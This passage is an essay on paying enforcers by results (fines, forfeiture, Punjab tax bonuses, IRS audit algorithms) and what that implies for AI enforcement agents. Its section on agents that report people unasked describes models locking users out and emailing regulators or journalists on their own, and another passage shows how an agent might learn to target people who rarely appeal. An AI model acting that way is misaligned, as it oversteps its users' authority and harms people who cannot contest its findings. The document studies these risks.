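A $900 penalty restrains the agent only in cases against people who are likely to contest a wrongful finding. The agent's threshold for filing is 80% against people who contest half of wrongful findings and zero against people who contest a tenth. Raising the second threshold to 80% would require a $4,900 penalty.

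Suppose an agent with a zero threshold files against 10,000 people, of whom only 500 have broken a rule, and a tenth of wrongful findings are contested. The vendor collects $1 million in rewards. Of the 9,500 innocent people, 950 contest and win, which costs the vendor $950,000. The vendor still makes $50,000, although 95% of the agent's findings were wrong. The agency sees that fewer than 10% of findings were overturned and may conclude that the system is quite accurate.

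The cost of a case also used to protect people who owed very little. An officer who spends $60 on each case and keeps 20% of what he recovers loses money on any recovery below $300, which gives him a reason to leave small debts alone. An agent on the same fee but with no costs would profit from collecting even $10.

Landes and Posner worried less about innocent people than these numbers seem to warrant. They expected framing an innocent person to be "a poor investment" normally, because the side telling the truth usually gets more for each dollar it spends on a case. That reasoning is plausible when both sides spend something, but it fails when the accused person cannot afford to spend anything or never opens the letter about the case.

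Becker and Stigler's rule that the loser reimburses legal expenses has a similar weakness. The reimbursement works as a penalty, *k*, but its size depends on what the defendant spent. A firm would pay heavily for wrongly accusing a company with a large legal team, but almost nothing for wrongly accusing someone who wrote their own appeal.

### Imperfect appeals, limited staff and reputation

Real appeals sometimes uphold wrongful findings and sometimes overturn correct ones. Suppose they overturn only 60% of the wrongful findings that people contest. If people contest half of all wrongful findings, appeals overturn only 30% of them, and the agent's threshold under the $900 penalty falls from 80% to about 67%.

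Suppose instead that appeals always clear the innocent, but that guilty people also contest half the time and a fifth of those who contest win. Even a case against someone who is certainly guilty then carries a 10% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $100 that cancels out the $100 reward. No case is worth filing, and a vendor that understood the terms would stop work. Unless appeals are accurate, heavy penalties will therefore deter good cases along with bad ones.

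Limited staff can keep a low threshold from producing findings against everyone, since an agency that can process only 1,000 cases a month cannot issue 10,000 findings. But a vendor paid for each finding will want the agency to process the vendor's most profitable cases, which may not be the ones with the strongest evidence. Under the $900 penalty, a case with a 90% chance of guilt is worth $50 to the vendor if the person belongs to the group that contests half the time, while a case with a 60% chance is worth $60 if the person belongs to the group that contests a tenth of the time.

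Human review also adds a cost, but the vendor may not bear it. If an agency employee spends an hour checking each case and the vendor doesn't pay for that hour, the vendor's own cost is still close to zero. Its threshold for filing therefore stays the same, and the employee has to filter out the weak cases.

Adamson and Rentschler model a police officer who divides a fixed budget between patrolling, which interrupts more thefts, and investigating, which makes it more likely that the person punished is the thief. The officer earns a bonus for each case that ends in a punishment. For each false conviction, the officer faces an expected reprimand equal to the penalty multiplied by the chance of a review.

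As the bonus grows relative to the reprimand, the officer patrols more and investigates less. Theft falls at first, but beyond a certain point so many of the wrong people are punished that stealing becomes more attractive and theft rises again. The clearance rate (the share of cases that end in a punishment) improves throughout, so an agency that judged the officer by it would see steady progress even while crime and false convictions increased.

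A firm's concern for its reputation works much like an extra penalty. A vendor that wants its contract renewed may turn down cases that would be profitable today, and a scandal could cost it far more than $900. This may be the strongest reason to think the formula exaggerates. But most wrongful findings become public only when someone contests them, so reputation too gives the least protection to people who stay silent. Random audits could help protect these people, because audits catch errors whether or not anyone complains.

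### Agents that do not calculate

The formula shows which cases are profitable to file, though an AI agent may never work that out. But a vendor that keeps whichever confidence setting earns the most after penalties will end up near the filing threshold, even if nobody at the firm has worked out the formula.

Training can also take an agent past that point. Appeals often take months, so a vendor that scores its agent on findings as they are issued will not count later reversals. The contest rate in training is then effectively zero, and a finding always scores better than no finding. Such an agent could keep filing cases that lose its vendor money. The contract's penalty would restrain it only if the vendor noticed the losses and changed the score or the settings.

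If the vendor includes overturned findings in the score, the agent may learn to prefer people who rarely appeal without ever estimating a contest rate. It only needs a detail in the files that tends to go with findings that stand, such as a postcode or the absence of a lawyer's name.

A model that has learned to insist on good evidence may also keep refusing weak cases that would be profitable, much as Claude Opus 4.7 kept to its rules under pressure in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The threshold is therefore a better guide to how a vendor's adjustments will change an agent's behavior over time than to how the agent will behave when first deployed.

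## Checking for over-enforcement

An agency that starts paying for results usually gets more findings, but that doesn't show whether the public has gained. If inspectors had been ignoring most offenders, the extra findings may be what lawmakers wanted. They amount to over-enforcement only when the harm from the additional cases, including wrongful findings, outweighs the benefit to the public. Five changes should make an agency suspect over-enforcement, although each can have an innocent explanation.

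| Warning sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rise but violations don't | Findings with an independent estimate of violations, such as random audits | The agency used to miss many real violations |
| The standard of proof falls | The accuracy of the additional findings with that of the earlier ones | The agency has taken on a type of case that is harder to prove |
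| Appeals overturn more findings | The share of contested findings that fail, and the results of rechecking uncontested ones | More people have legal help |
| Petty cases crowd out serious ones | The harm involved in each month's cases, and progress on the most serious | Serious offences have become rarer |
| Sanctions exceed what the case needs | Penalties for similar conduct before and after the reward changed | The legislature raised the penalties |

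A fall in the standard of proof is easy to miss if average accuracy still looks respectable. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 findings a month and 95% are correct. The agency then introduces a fee for each finding, and the agent makes 1,500, of which 85% are correct. If the original 1,000 are still among them, the other 500 consist of 325 correct findings and 175 wrongful ones. The agency should judge the fee by the accuracy of those additional findings, which is only 65%.

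Reversals can mislead too, because they cover only the findings that people contest. An agency should also recheck a random sample of uncontested findings.

### Tax collectors in Punjab

The most informative test of paying enforcers by results took place in Punjab, Pakistan. The province's property tax department divides urban areas into 482 "circles", each with a team of three officials who decide what owners owe. Khan, Khwaja and Olken worked with the provincial government to randomly assign 218 circles to incentive pay for two years (*Tax Farming Redux*, 2016). On average, teams received 30% of what they collected above a forecast based on past revenue. Many officials at least doubled their salaries.

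The trial compared three versions of the scheme. The first rewarded revenue alone. The second also added or subtracted up to three quarters of an official's base salary, depending on how the circle ranked in an independent survey of taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of their tax assessments. The third used a longer list of criteria and let managers adjust the bonus at their discretion.

Over the two years, revenue grew by about 41% in the circles with incentive pay and 28% in the others. The version that rewarded revenue alone did best, earning the government a return of 35% to 51% after bonuses. The version with the survey returned only 14% to 28%. It made taxpayers slightly happier, but its assessments were, if anything, a little less accurate. The discretionary version raised so little extra current-year revenue that chance could explain it, and taxpayers rated its service worst.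 These results weaken the case for fixing a crude reward by adding measures of quality to it.

Most of the warning signs did not appear. Property tax in Punjab follows a formula based on a building's size, location and use, so the researchers could survey properties, calculate the correct tax on each and compare it with the official bill. Incentive pay did not change the bills' average accuracy across all properties. Khan and colleagues also checked every appeal in a sample of 22 circles and found no meaningful difference in appeals between circles with incentive pay and those without. The sums under appeal were at most 1.5% of annual revenue.

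The additional findings also held up. In a typical circle with incentive pay, officials added or revalued 83 more properties than the roughly 97 they would otherwise have dealt with. Ordinary properties in Punjab were undertaxed, but reassessed ones paid about the right amount on average. That average hides individual mistakes, because overpayments cancel out underpayments. On an index of error in either direction, reassessed properties scored about 0.28, compared with 0.34 for ordinary ones, so their assessments were more accurate but still far from perfect.

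The harm came through corruption. Khan and colleagues asked owners what someone with a similar property would pay tax officials unofficially, because few people would answer a direct question about their own bribes. The amount owners reported was about 594 rupees (roughly $6), or 32%, higher in circles with incentive pay. That estimate is imprecise, but owners also reported more frequent bribes. Most owners in those circles paid no more tax than before.

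Becker and Stigler's argument about bribery explains how revenue and bribes could both go up. Suppose an inspector can save an owner 10,000 rupees by recording a shop as a home. On a flat salary, he might do it for 1,000. If his team would earn 30% of the extra tax, he gives up 3,000 by cooperating, so he will want at least that much. Any bribe between 3,000 and 10,000 rupees leaves both sides better off. Some owners will pay the larger bribe, and others will pay their tax instead. The trial's results fit this pattern, with the owners of a few valuable properties paying much more tax and many other owners facing higher bribes.

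Punjab is a less useful precedent for AI agents than its revenue figures suggest. Officials with incentive pay did not report working longer hours, and they spent less time in the field. More than half of the "new" properties they added to the tax rolls were built before 2011, and so before the trial began. The researchers think inspectors probably already knew about them. The bonus led officials to use information they already had. An AI agent with the same information would have no private arrangement with the owners, so it might produce much of the gain without a bonus.

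### Police who keep what they seize

American police can use *civil forfeiture* to take property they connect with a crime, even if no court ever convicts the owner. The government generally needs to show only that its case is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than in a criminal trial. In 1984, Congress deliberately turned this power into an incentive by letting local police keep most of the proceeds from drug cases they handled with the federal government.

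*Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson 2004, published as a journal article in 2007) examined how much police gained from the money they seized. County governments set police budgets and can reduce them when police bring in money from seizures. For each dollar that police seized through the federal programme, counties cut the police budget by roughly a dollar or more the following year. They cut it by much less for seizures under state law, perhaps 25 to 40 cents per dollar, and possibly not at all. Measuring a reward therefore requires subtracting what other bodies take away in response to it.

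Police seized more when they kept more of the proceeds. Baicker and Jacobson compared seizures in five states with different sharing rules, such as New York, where police received 40% of the proceeds, and California, where they received 65%. Where the legal share was 10 percentage points higher, police seized about 19 cents more per resident each year under state law, and a further 9 cents if counties tended not to cut police budgets in response. These differences are large compared with average seizures under state law, which were $1.14 per resident.

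Where police could actually keep the money, they also made more drug arrests relative to arrests for serious crimes, and more of the drug arrests were for possession instead of selling. Baicker and Jacobson recall that in the 1980s New York City's police had orders to set up roadblocks on the southbound side of a highway, where they would find buyers carrying cash, rather than on the northbound side, where they would find sellers carrying drugs. Every one of the resulting arrests might have been lawful, but a police force that wanted to disrupt the drug trade would probably have stopped northbound traffic instead.

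These results come from only five states, whose sharing rules did not change during the years studied, so other differences between the states could account for some of the results. In *The Effects of Asset Forfeiture on Policing*, Kelly and Kole (2016) used data on police agencies over time and found some statistical support for the idea that forfeiture changes the intensity and pattern of policing, but concluded that the effects were "very weak" in economic terms. The safest reading is that police respond to the money, though researchers still dispute how much.

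The incentive may also have done a great deal of good. Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2021), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, found that after the 1984 law, crime fell by about 17% in places where it let police keep more than state law had allowed. If that estimate is right, the programme could have been worth having despite some abusive seizures. But Kelly, in a later study for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, found no meaningful effect on crime in more than a decade of federal forfeiture data. Both results could be right, because the first covers the introduction of the incentive and the second covers a programme that was already well established. Even so, a buyer has no reliable figure for the benefit.

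### Tickets when the budget falls short

Researchers can look for findings without violations by studying what happens after a county's tax revenue falls, because the fall gives officials a reason to want more fines but gives drivers no obvious reason to speed. *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) studied counties in North Carolina from 1990 to 2003. Police issued significantly more tickets in the year after revenue fell, and when the decline was 10% worse, the growth rate of tickets was 6.4% higher. The number of tickets did not fall back when revenue recovered, which a public-safety explanation would also have to account for.

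Researchers have found similar responses elsewhere. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's research summary, *Political Economy at Any Speed*, reports that fines in 350 Massachusetts municipalities were more likely and larger where property tax revenue was lower. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky et al., 2019) found that police seized more property when local governments ran deficits, but only where officials could easily keep the revenue. That condition separates the effect of the reward from other effects of hard times. If poverty or unemployment alone had caused the increase, seizures should have risen with deficits regardless of who kept the money.

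None of this shows that the extra tickets were wrongful. Most roads have so many speeding drivers that an officer who wants to write ten more tickets can usually find ten more real offences. Over-enforcement would mean that the extra tickets improved road safety too little to justify the cost to drivers and the officers' time. Revenue data can give grounds to suspect this, but confirming it requires accident records.

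Courts can increase a penalty after the police have issued it. In Fortune (2023), a group of public-finance scholars reported that judges in cities short of money often use their position to raise revenue from traffic tickets, for instance by adding penalties to unpaid ones. A driver who ignores a small fine may end up owing much more without committing another traffic offence. An agency that hands collection to an AI agent should therefore compare the final amount people owe with the original penalty, since a vendor with a percentage fee earns more from every surcharge.

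### Fines and unsolved crimes

Raising revenue can also take police time away from serious cases. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) combined financial records from 5,935 American municipalities with the share of crimes their police solved in 2007 and 2012. On average, these municipalities raised about 2% of their own revenue from fines, fees and forfeitures.

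Among municipalities in the same county, the share of violent crimes solved was about 0.2 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of revenue that came from fines. The estimate is only marginally statistically significant. There was no such relationship for property crime.

Cities that rely on fines may differ from others in ways that make crimes harder to solve, such as poor relations between residents and the police. To account for this, Goldstein and colleagues used average commuting time as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. Longer commutes put more drivers in front of traffic police, which raises revenue from fines, and they argue that commuting doesn't otherwise affect how many crimes are solved. They estimated that each additional percentage point of revenue from fines reduced the share of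 violent crimes solved by 6.1 points and of property crimes by more than 8 points.

The larger estimate is hard to believe. It would imply that the share of violent crimes solved is 49 percentage points lower in a city that gets 10% of its revenue from fines than in a similar city at the average of 2%. The comparison within counties implies a difference of about 1.5 points. Long commutes may well affect police work in other ways. For example, residents who are away for more of the day see less of what happens on their own streets.

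Goldstein and colleagues attribute the effect to smaller municipalities, where police forces average 20 officers, who handle both traffic and investigations. Larger cities have specialised detectives whom a mayor can't easily send out to write tickets. This explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. In the comparison within counties, the estimated effect was 0.23 points in smaller places and 0.20 in larger ones. The main difference is that the estimate for larger places is much less precise.

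An AI agent can write tickets without taking a detective off a murder case, and could even free officers to investigate. But the shortage of staff is likely to reappear among the people who review the agent's cases, hear appeals and answer the telephone. If an agent triples the number of small overpayment cases, the agency's senior investigators may spend their week on disputes over $50. A growing delay in serious cases that the agent doesn't handle would be a sign of this.

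### How salaried offices come to prefer money

In most cities, fines go into the general budget and no police officer receives a share. The pressure reaches officers through mayors, who appoint police chiefs, and chiefs, who give orders. Lemos and Minzner describe how similar pressure can affect agencies staffed by salaried lawyers, even when nobody intends to enforce too much. An agency that keeps its recoveries still considers the public benefit and the cost of a case, but it has an added reason to act and no added reason to hold back, so its borderline decisions all shift toward enforcement.

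Rewarding enforcers for revenue also shifts their choice of sanction. A court order that forces a company to change its methods produces no revenue, and the company may gladly pay a large sum to avoid it. Both sides can then settle for money and leave the harmful practice partly intact. Lemos and Minzner give the example of developers who damage wetlands. Regulators used to require them to restore or protect wetlands elsewhere, but have begun to accept payments instead, which may not go towards protecting wetlands.

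For a related reason, an agency that keeps the proceeds has less incentive to prevent violations. A private person who sues over an injury has to suffer it first, which discourages people from letting harm happen for the sake of the damages. A public agency doesn't suffer the harm, so it can earn money from violations it could have stopped. Keeping the proceeds also doesn't guarantee that an agency will pursue the most important offenders. Large companies can afford to fight, and several quick wins against smaller opponents may bring in more money for the same effort.

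Lemos and Minzner give the US Consumer Product Safety Commission as an example of an agency that enforces too little. Its recalls of dangerous products had become slow and incomplete, and it imposed almost no fines. In 2008 Congress raised the maximum penalty for each violator from $1.25 million to $15 million. Total penalties rose from about $3.7 million that year to $9.8 million in 2009, then averaged only $4.9 million over the following three years. The commission could impose larger fines but had no additional reason to do so. Lemos and Minzner think that letting the commission keep a share of the penalties, at least up to a cap, might have helped.

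### Whistleblowers and bounty hunters

The False Claims Act is the most prominent case in which a large reward for enforcement seems to have worked. It lets a private person who knows of fraud against the American government sue the wrongdoer on the government's behalf. A successful whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the money recovered (Marginal Revolution, *Privatizing Law Enforcement*, 2025). The law is especially useful in Medicare, which relies on hospitals and doctors to report their work honestly. An employee may know that a bill is false when nobody in the government has any reason to suspect it.

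People filed far more of these suits once Congress made them easier and more lucrative in 1986. The Justice Department had been receiving about six a year, and it received 3,326 over the next 14 years, according to Lemos and Minzner. Health care alone has since produced more than 7,000 whistleblower suits and over $32 billion in recoveries, according to NBER's *Assessing the Impact of The False Claims Act on Healthcare Delivery*.

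Recoveries show how much the government got back, but the public benefit depends more on how much fraud the suits prevented. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, matched several successful lawsuits with large samples of Medicare claims to see how billing changed afterwards. The suits cost the government little and ended in settlements worth $1.9 billion, and Leder-Luis estimates that deterrence saved Medicare nearly $19 billion more.

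Lower spending could also mean that frightened doctors stopped providing care that patients needed. Leder-Luis checked for this in a case about fraudulent spine surgery and found that the changes in care modestly improved patients' health.

The estimate covers only lawsuits that succeeded, so a tenfold return can't be assumed to be typical of all the suits the reward encourages. David Ogden, a lawyer who defends companies against whistleblowers and has campaigned with the US Chamber of Commerce to reform the law, told PBS's *Whistleblowers win with False Claims Act, but does it actually deter fraud?* that the vast majority of cases are dismissed or abandoned because so many lack merit. He also complained that the penalties can be out of proportion to the fraud. Ogden's clients would benefit from a weaker law, but he points to a real gap in the evidence. A full accounting would subtract what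 innocent companies spent on their defence and the value of any useful services they gave up for fear of a suit.

Bounty hunters who chase people who have skipped bail are another favourable example. Lemos and Minzner cite research by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, who found "strong evidence" that bounty hunters were much better than the police at recapturing defendants. The rewarded task is unusually clear. A court has already recorded that the defendant failed to appear, and the bounty hunter can't earn the reward by bringing in somebody else.

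### What the successes have in common

In Punjab and in Medicare, many violations were going unpunished before anyone offered a reward, so more enforcement was likely to help and enforcers had enough real violations to pursue. Having many unpunished violations is necessary for a good result but not sufficient, because an enforcer can keep finding real speeders long after the tickets have stopped making the road safer.

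Over-enforcement is easier to detect when someone without a stake in the reward can establish the truth. Punjab's tax formula let surveyors check the officials' work. A whistleblower has to persuade a court or negotiate a settlement with a company that has its own lawyers. A fugitive's identity is easy to confirm. Civil forfeiture has a much weaker check, because police take the property first and an owner can struggle to recover it even after a court has acquitted him of the related charges.

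A person who brings a weak case should also stand to lose something. Whistleblowers risk their careers, may have to pay lawyers, and get nothing if they lose. These risks give people with only a vague suspicion good reason to stay out of court, which filters out weak cases before a judge sees them. By contrast, a patrol officer who writes a doubtful ticket loses a few minutes at most.

AI agents remove this last protection almost completely, because each additional case costs almost nothing. An agency that cites the False Claims Act to justify paying its vendor a contingency fee should therefore ask what the vendor loses when a case fails. If it loses only the fee, the arrangement is more like ticketing than whistleblowing. The other two conditions may be easier to meet. An agency can audit a random sample of files to estimate how many violations it is missing, and have staff on flat salaries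 check the agent's work.

### AI agents that report people unasked

AI agents can be overzealous even when nobody rewards them for it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes tests in which the model, working as an agent with command-line access, came across serious wrongdoing by its user. When its instructions told it to take initiative, the model often did something drastic, such as locking the user out of computer systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one test it found plans to falsify safety data from a drug trial and wrote to American regulators without being asked. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if an agent had seen incomplete or misleading information.

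Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, also from 2025. They gave agents ordinary tasks in a range of staged workplaces, left evidence of misconduct among the files, and recorded whether the agents disclosed it to outsiders without the user's instruction or knowledge. Some model families disclosed misconduct far more often than others. A prompt encouraging the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. Agents reported less often when their task was more complex, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

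These results come from models that developers have since replaced, and they concern unprompted reporting, whereas reporting violations is an enforcement agent's job. They are still useful to anyone writing such an agent's instructions. If a general appeal to morality makes an ordinary office agent more likely to contact a regulator, a line such as "act boldly to protect public funds" might make an enforcement agent more likely to recommend a sanction. An agency could therefore remove every target from the prompt and still have an overzealous agent. The finding about workflows suggests that an agent with a clear procedure for doubtful cases, such as sending them to a named employee, may be less likely to escalate them on its own.

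The tests can't show how often an agent would accuse innocent people, because all the files contained real misconduct. Measuring that requires files that look suspicious but have an innocent explanation, such as one in which a claimant's income appears twice because an employer changed its name. If an agent reported every fraud and half of these innocent cases, a test that contained only frauds would not reveal the false accusations.

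No published experiment appears to have varied the reward for flagging violations and measured the effect on an AI agent's accuracy. Such an experiment would give the same agent the same files, with known answers, under several rewards, including none, and count the wrongful findings under each. The benchmark by Li and colleagues comes closest, but every run has a target. The prediction that a bounty or contingency fee will make AI agents enforce too much therefore depends on evidence from human enforcers, on what vendors stand to gain, and on experiments in which agents broke rules to reach other kinds of targets.

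## Checking who is targeted

An enforcer paid by results usually has to choose among more possible cases than it can pursue. If it prefers cases that cost little to bring and are likely to stand, it can end up pursuing poor people, immigrants or a racial minority more than others, even if it wishes them no harm. A *vulnerable target* is a person or firm that seldom contests a wrongful finding because they lack money, time, knowledge, language skills or legal help. The filing threshold falls as the contest rate falls, so evidence too weak to use against a company with lawyers may be worth using against a tenant without one.

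Makowsky et al. explain how this works for police. Victims report burglaries, and the public judges officers by how many they solve. People rarely report drug possession or jaywalking, so the number of arrests depends mostly on how hard officers look, and where. Officers who want revenue will look where an arrest takes the least effort. A street market is easier to watch than a private home where someone sells cocaine to friends, and in the United States street sellers are more often Black. Arrests near a university may also bring complaints from administrators and parents, while residents of a poorer neighbourhood may have little influence over the police. These differences can produce a racial gap in arrests even where drug use is equal.

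The law can also make contesting a case expensive. According to Makowsky et al., owners in Illinois who wanted seized property back generally had to post a bond of $100 or 10% of its value, whichever was greater, and had to pay the government's legal fees if they lost. Few people would hire a lawyer and take that risk to recover a $900 car.

Contest rates can differ between groups even where nobody earns a bounty. The Tax Policy Center's *State and Local Government Revenues and Racial Disparities* cites research finding that Black and Latino homeowners bear a property tax burden 10% to 13% higher than white homeowners. Part of the gap comes from differences in appeals against tax assessments.

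### Three explanations for the same gap

If an enforcer makes twice as many findings per 1,000 people against one group as against another, it may be choosing easy cases that nobody contests, it may be prejudiced, or the first group may break the rule more often. More than one of these causes may be at work, but they call for different remedies. Changing the reward would do little about prejudice, for example, and it could be a mistake if the first group does break the rule more often.

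| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cheap, uncontested cases | The gap narrows when the reward ends or when contesting gets easier; people in the same group who have lawyers face fewer weak cases |
| Prejudice | The gap remains without a reward, and between people whose cases are equally cheap and equally likely to be contested |
| Different violation rates | Checks on randomly chosen people find a similar gap in actual violations |

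If findings against one group are often wrong, differences in violations probably don't explain the whole gap in findings between groups. But accuracy alone can't distinguish a prejudiced enforcer from a profit-seeking one, because both will act on weak evidence. Distinguishing them requires changing the reward, or the chance that a finding is challenged, while keeping the group the same.

Testing who an AI agent targets is easy. A tester can submit the same file with and without a lawyer's name, then under a different claimant's name. Researchers who study police have to look instead for places where budgets or laws happen to differ.

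### Police and city fines

Birmingham's arrest bounty fits the prediction about vulnerable targets. The Black workers whom the police pursued could do little except leave, and the scheme ended only when employers, who had influence over the city, objected. But prejudice might have led the police to pursue Black workers even without a bounty. The Cato Institute review gives no arrest figures for white gamblers or for years before the bounty, so we can't tell how much the reward contributed.

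Ferguson, Missouri, is better documented. The US Justice Department investigated its police after an officer shot Michael Brown, and its 2015 report, which Makowsky et al. quote, found that city officials "routinely" urged the police chief to raise more revenue through enforcement. Officers of all ranks said they felt this pressure. *Who Pays for Government?* (Sances and You, 2017) reports that about 20% of the city's revenue came from fines and related sources. Officials wanted more of this revenue to cover a large shortfall in sales tax.

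Between 2011 and 2013, Black people received 95% of Ferguson's charges for "manner of walking in roadway" and 94% of its charges for failure to comply. These shares are extreme even for a city with a Black majority, and both charges leave a lot to an officer's discretion. The Justice Department concluded that different violation rates could not explain the burden on Black residents. The remaining explanations are prejudice and pressure to raise revenue, and both probably contributed.

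Sances and You looked for the same pattern in 9,143 American cities. In 2012, 86% collected some revenue from fines and court fees, and the average across all cities was about $8 per resident. The cities with the largest Black share of the population collected roughly $12 to $19 more per resident than those with the smallest. The lower figure adjusts for income, crime, police numbers, city finances and other differences.

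These are totals for whole cities, so they don't show who paid the fines. Sances and You also warn against strong conclusions about cause. They suggest that cities short of money may target poor and minority residents because those residents are less likely to complain, or that cities may use fines as a means of social control.

One of their results favours the first explanation. In a smaller sample of 3,764 cities, the link between Black population and fines was about half as strong where at least one city councillor was Black. A councillor can pass on complaints or notice how much of the budget depends on fines, which makes residents less vulnerable without changing how often they break the law. But cities that elect Black councillors may differ in other ways. A city that used fines for social control might also stop if a councillor objected.

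Makowsky et al. come closest to isolating the effect of the reward. They studied 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments from 2002 to 2012, and compared states where police could keep at least half of what they seized with states where they couldn't. If police seek revenue, a local budget deficit should affect arrests differently in the two groups of states. Prejudice alone would not obviously produce that difference.

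Drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people responded to deficits differently depending on whether police could keep the proceeds, while drug arrests of white people did not. Arrests for drunk driving followed the same racial pattern. Makowsky et al. say that arrests rose with deficits where police could keep the proceeds, but their fullest estimates suggest that drug arrests of Black people hardly changed in those places and fell where police could not keep the proceeds, perhaps because the police had less money to work with. The reward seems to have protected profitable arrests from cuts more than it added new ones.

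The incentive also affected prostitution arrests of white people, which is hard to explain by racial prejudice alone. But an officer under pressure to raise money may let prejudice decide whom he stops, and Makowsky et al. acknowledge that their method is less able to detect this. Their comparison also depends on only five states where police could not keep the proceeds.

Legislatures can exempt vulnerable people from a results-based scheme. Private agencies that collect overdue federal taxes earn a percentage of what they recover. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 stopped the IRS from sending them the debts of people whose income is at most twice the federal poverty level.

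### Tax audits chosen by an algorithm

The IRS offers a closer precedent for AI agents, because software chooses many of the returns to audit and nobody earns a commission on an audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against people whose race they knew from other records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

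Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports working people on low incomes. The credit is *refundable*, meaning the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants heavily, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants.

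Elzayn and colleagues judged deliberate discrimination an unlikely cause, since the selection was largely automated and the software had no information about race. They also found that Black claimants did not owe more unreported tax. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

They then simulated other ways of choosing audits, using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Those audits showed what would be found even for people the normal process would have ignored. When the simulated software looked for wrongly claimed refundable credits, as the IRS's main programme for EITC audits did, it chose Black claimants more often than others. It chose them less often when it looked for the largest total of unreported tax from any source.

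The difference comes from two kinds of violation. The claimants who owed the most typically had business income and had hidden enough of it to appear eligible for the credit. They were disproportionately not Black. Most of what they owed was ordinary income tax, so software that counted only wrongly claimed credits gave them too little priority. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules about who may claim a child, and those violations lead to larger corrections to the credit itself.

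A difference in violations therefore explains part of the gap, but it mattered so much only because the IRS chose to pursue that type of violation. The gap was still larger than the difference in wrongly claimed credits would justify. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the available data, such as records used to infer who has custody of a child, predict violations less well for some groups than for others.

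An earlier version of the paper, by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), found that designing the software to minimise the *no-change rate* (the share of audits that lead to no correction) also tended to increase audits of Black taxpayers. An agency could easily adopt that goal to spare innocent people pointless audits.

### Predicting an error or predicting dollars

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect across incomes. Random audits from 2010 to 2014 showed that richer people were more likely to understate their tax by at least $200 and that the highest earners understated it by the most. Yet in the later years the IRS audited people with the lowest incomes about as often as those with the highest.

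The researchers trained several models on the random audits and used each to select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average share that the IRS audited in those years. Some models ranked people by the probability of an error above $200, and others by the expected dollar size of the error. Two of the models below are *random forests*, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The last row shows what the results would have been with perfect knowledge of everyone's errors.

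| Model and what it predicted | Unreported tax found per year | Audits with little or no correction | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model similar to the IRS's, any error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $210 million |
| Random forest, any error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $80 million |
| Random forest, dollars owed | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $500 million |
| Perfect knowledge | $29.4 billion | 0% | $330 million |

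The random forest that predicted any error was the most accurate of the three at finding people who had made one, but it found the least money. It mostly selected people with low to middle incomes and nobody from the top fifth. Large errors by rich people are harder to predict, so ranking people by their probability of error puts small, nearly certain errors first.

Predicting dollars owed instead of errors moved audits towards people with high incomes and more than tripled the money found, although nearly a quarter of the audits found little or nothing wrong. In this case, the money target protected the poor better than a target that counted errors. It also worked better than standard methods for making algorithms fair. When Black and colleagues required the error-predicting model to catch the same share of people with errors in each income group, the money it found fell to about $700 million,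 and it still chose too few of the highest earners.

The two predictions resemble two ways of paying the vendor of an enforcement agent. A bounty pays the same for a $300 error as for a $300,000 one, so it rewards the vendor for finding whichever errors are easiest to predict. A contingency fee pays more for the larger error. On this evidence, a bounty for each overpayment would push a vendor towards targeting poor people more than a percentage fee would.

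But a vendor keeps its fee minus its costs, and costs change the result. Audits of people in the top tenth by income cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the average audit of an EITC claimant takes only five hours. Black and colleagues therefore ran their models again, limiting spending to $125 million instead of limiting the number of audits. When the models chose the audits with the highest return per dollar spent, they selected low-income people almost exclusively, even when trained to predict dollars owed.

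With a budget of $125 million, using the random forest to rank people by return per dollar found about $21 billion, while ranking them by dollars owed found about $2 billion. An agency with a small budget would be strongly tempted to rank by return per dollar, because it would give up a great deal of revenue by not auditing poor people.

These audits are cheap partly because the IRS conducts them by post and counts an unanswered letter against the taxpayer. Black and colleagues cite a study of EITC audits by mail in which up to 75% ended in a finding because the taxpayer did not reply, the letter could not be delivered or the reply was insufficient. Some of those taxpayers had surely claimed too much, but others may have moved house or been unable to get a letter from a child's school in time. The IRS can reach a finding against any of them without establishing whether they claimed too much.

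An AI agent might reduce this bias by making complicated returns cheaper to examine. If a rich person's return cost no more to audit than a poor person's, auditors would recover the most per dollar by pursuing the largest debts. But rich taxpayers would still have accountants and lawyers to dispute the result. Black and colleagues' cost figures leave out the time auditors spend on appeals, and if an agent made every audit cheap, appeals would be a larger share of the remaining cost.

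### Models that learned whom to manipulate

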